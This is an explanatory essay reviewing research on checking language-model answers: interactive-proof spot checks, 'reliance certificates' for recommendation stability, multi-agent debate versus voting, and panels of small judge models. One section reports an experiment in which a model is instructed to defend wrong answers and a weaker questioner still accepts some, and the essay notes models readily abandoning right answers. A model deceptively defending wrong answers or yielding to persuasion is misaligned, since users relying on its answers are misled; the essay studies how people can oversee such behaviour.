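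Other kinds of help may work better than explanations. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites two examples. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced overreliance on AI more by making people think for themselves than by giving them explanations alone. In an exploratory experiment on graduate admissions by Ma and colleagues (2025), discussing the decision with a language model improved people's decisions and their reliance on AI.

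### What a quotation adds

A quotation gives the user something to check. GopherCite, a 2022 model from DeepMind, learned from human feedback to quote a passage in support of its answers. A user who relies on such an answer needs the passage to be real, to be true and to support the claim. The model must also not have left out better evidence against the claim.

Software can check that a quoted passage appears in its source, as it did in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories. In those debates, the story also determined the correct answer. A web page can be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a retrieved source doesn't show whether the source is correct.

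Few users will open every citation. If one of five citations fails to support its claim, a user who opens one at random has a 20% chance of finding the problem, but that chance may drop to zero if the user opens the one the model recommends.

### Checking an answer by questioning the model

Zhang and colleagues turn this kind of spot check into a formal procedure. They build on interactive proofs, a method from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

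Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet for this to be true, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and draws one at random. The model points to the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the claim. If it passes, the organiser draws again. The organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it if time runs out first. The organiser can ask the model for explanations, but they don't count as evidence.

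Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the user carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the user does carry it out correctly. Then a false claim passes one check with probability at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1-q)$$

A false claim passes all *n* checks with probability at most *q̄*ⁿ. If an honest model supplies what a check needs with probability at least *a*, a true claim passes all *n* checks with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. More checks therefore catch more false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail.

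The procedure works well for checking the product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers. A simple random test catches a wrong product at least half the time, so *q* is 0.5. If *c* and *a* are both 99%, a wrong product passes five tests at most 3.3% of the time, and a right one passes at least 90% of the time. This meets Zhang and colleagues' targets of at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections. The user could instead redo the whole multiplication, which would be a perfect check if done correctly. But if the user did it correctly only 93.8% of the time, up to 6.2% of wrong products could pass. These reliabilities are assumptions, and when Zhang and colleagues assume that the full multiplication is half as demanding, it also meets both targets.

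The schedule is much harder to check this way. If it breaks one of its 100 requirements, a random draw picks the broken one only 1% of the time. With *c* at 90%, the organiser would need more than 300 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and leave a 1% chance of missing the conflict. With either method, if the organiser can mistake a sound requirement for a broken one, a good schedule would almost certainly fail at some point. Random checks save work when a single mistake shows up in many of them, as in the matrix test.

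A user can verify a claim without knowing how the model produced it or assuming that the model is honest, if the following conditions hold. The claim must be definitely true or false and must stay fixed during the review. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. The user must have time for enough checks and be able to carry them out reliably, even if the model deliberately words its replies confusingly. Contested judgements and matters of taste don't meet these conditions.

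Nobody has tested the procedure with people, and earlier evidence suggests that small checks are not always reliable. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second model took the user's place and asked questions freely, without the prescribed checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 difficult science questions. Answers that Sonnet never changed and Haiku accepted were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. Questioning did not help on harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers without a change but only 25% of its right ones. A stronger pair did better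 on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5, accepted 37% of the wrong first answers without a change and 73% of the right ones.

When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions, Haiku accepted 6% to 9% of them. It had accepted 15% (7 of 47) of the mistakes Sonnet made on its own, perhaps because Sonnet made them on questions that were also hard for Haiku. A user who lacks the knowledge to check an answer may accept such mistakes too.

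### Does the recommendation survive a change of context?

Many recommendations cannot be settled by breaking them into separate checks. For these, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate", which records whether a model keeps its recommendation when the question changes. The model chooses between two options, for example recommending a laptop over a tablet for college students, and another model writes variations of the question.

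| Test | Example of a variation | Result if the recommendation first reverses here |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same question, ten more times | No warrant |
| Rewording | Tablet named first, or "Which is worse?" | No warrant |
| Narrower context | Engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Wider or related context | High-school students | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that never reverses counts as strongly justified. A reversal in a narrower context is not necessarily a fault, because a tablet may well be better for some students. The user can learn from the reversal which detail to settle before acting.

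The certificate can differ from the model's stated confidence. Two models gave 100% confidence in their answers on whether an artist does better selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their answers when asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 45% confidence in its answer on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet that answer passed every test.

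The certificate can't show that a recommendation is right. A model with a firm misconception would keep it through every variation, and Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything. The tests also ignore the model's stated reasons, so they measure whether the recommendation is stable, not whether those reasons support it. They are also strict, since one reversal is enough to fail. A model that prefers the same option 95% of the time would pass ten repetitions only about 60% of the time.

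To validate the certificate, Vardi and Sedoc compared it with how much people agreed on the same 100 questions. Stronger warrant correlated with greater agreement for all seven models. The correlation was significant for six of them, ranging from 0.37 to 0.59. But agreement is a weak substitute for correctness. When asked whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact per unit of energy, people split roughly 64 to 36, although the answer is not seriously in doubt. Five of the seven models received basic warrant on that question.

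In a further test, experts assigned or reviewed the expected category for each of 40 questions. The certificate matched that category on 30% of the questions with the weakest model and 60% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while guessing would match 25%. It is still unknown whether people make better decisions when they see a certificate.

### Several models in discussion

A developer can ask several models and let them compare answers instead of testing one model's answer. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, but it has little in common with debate before a judge, because the models aren't assigned sides to defend or rewarded for winning.

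Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used version of debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes an updated answer. They repeat this for a few rounds.

In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model guessed the number of rubies and got 225 gems. The other worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595. After reading this, the first copy corrected the rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It accepted 595 in the next round.

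Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of a 2023 version of ChatGPT and two rounds of discussion. On sums with six two-digit numbers, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote without discussion 69.0%, and discussion 81.8%. On the word problems in GSM8K, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, so voting alone accounted for half of the gain. Discussion also made biographies of computer scientists more accurate (73.8%, against 66.0% for a single copy), but the team did not report a majority vote for comparison.

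### Voting without discussion

Voting needs to be part of the comparison because it can improve accuracy without any exchange of reasons. If three models are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are right is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

A discussion that raised accuracy from 70% to 78% would therefore have achieved nothing that counting the first answers could not.

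Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All copies read each other, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All copies read each other, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each copy reads only some of the others, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
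| One central copy combines the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting had the highest average for both models, even though it used five answers per question and two rounds of full discussion used fifteen. Longer discussions did worse than short ones. For Qwen, voting's whole advantage came from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and two rounds of full discussion scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods scored nearly the same (73.2% and 73.4%). For Llama, voting stayed more than 2 points ahead even without arithmetic.

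Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model of discussion, each copy keeps a tally of support for each possible answer and picks an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After reading the group's answers, it adds one to an answer's tally for each copy that gave it.

Suppose a copy starts with 7 points for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so it is right 70% of the time. It then reads five answers, including its own. On average 3.5 of them are right, and its new share for the right answer is

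$$\frac{7 + 3.5}{10 + 5} = 0.7$$

In a particular discussion the share may rise to 80% if all five answers are right or fall to 60% if only two are, but across discussions it averages 70% after every round. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

Discussion makes the vote slightly less accurate in this example, because the five copies are more likely to make the same mistake once they have all read the same answers. A vote among them is right 83.7% of the time before discussion and about 82.6% of the time after one round.

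The proof assumes that the copies count each other's answers and ignore the reasons. A defender of discussion would reject this assumption, because people discuss things in the hope that good arguments will persuade more than bad ones. If good arguments do persuade more, copies with wrong answers will switch more readily than copies with right ones, and average accuracy will rise. The proof leaves out this possibility, so the experiments are better evidence. They suggest that small models do not choose answers much better by reading the arguments than they would by counting the answers.

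### Models that discuss a verdict

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested discussion among models acting as judges. Each judge had at most 14 billion parameters. It saw a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the discussions, three judges gave verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. If they did not all agree, the majority decided.

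No group of judges scored higher after discussion than its strongest member did alone. The best result after discussion, 87.04%, came from three copies of Qwen3-4B, a model that scored 87.81% on its own. The best group of different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of right or wrong gives the judges little to discuss, and that a confident judge with the wrong verdict can persuade the others to abandon the right one.

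Voting barely helped either. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge. If three judges with 89% accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right nearly 97% of the time, so these judges must have shared most of their mistakes. The calculation for three models at 70% also assumes independent mistakes, so it is optimistic.

### When discussion has helped

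Whether discussion raises the models' average accuracy depends on who changes their mind. Suppose a share *p* of the models start with the right answer. If a share *u* of the wrong ones switch to it and a share *d* of the right ones abandon it, accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,u - p\,d$$

If *p* is 70%, discussion raises accuracy only when wrong models switch to the right answer at more than 2.3 times the rate at which right models abandon it. If *p* is 88%, about the level of the better judges in *SLMJury*, the ratio must be more than seven. Discussion therefore has to be much more selective in which answers it changes when the models are already accurate, and many models give up right answers easily.

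This may explain why Du and colleagues got better final answers from prompts that made the copies more stubborn. They found the models rather agreeable and thought RLHF might be one cause. Choi and colleagues also improved on ordinary discussion by giving right answers more influence than wrong ones. To do this in practice, a developer needs some way to tell which answers are likely to be right, and a reliable way to tell would be useful even without discussion.

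Discussion can also produce a correct answer that no model gave at first, whereas a vote can only choose among the first answers. Du and colleagues describe cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, because the copies found mistakes in each other's reasoning. Such cases should be more common when the models know different things or make different mistakes, which fits the gains that Carro and colleagues saw in their mixed panels.

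Whether debate helps may also depend on the task. Laddha and colleagues contrast their results with those of Chan and colleagues (2024), who found that discussion improved models' evaluations of open-ended text. One judge may notice a strength or weakness in the writing that another missed, so the judges can exchange more than a verdict of right or wrong.
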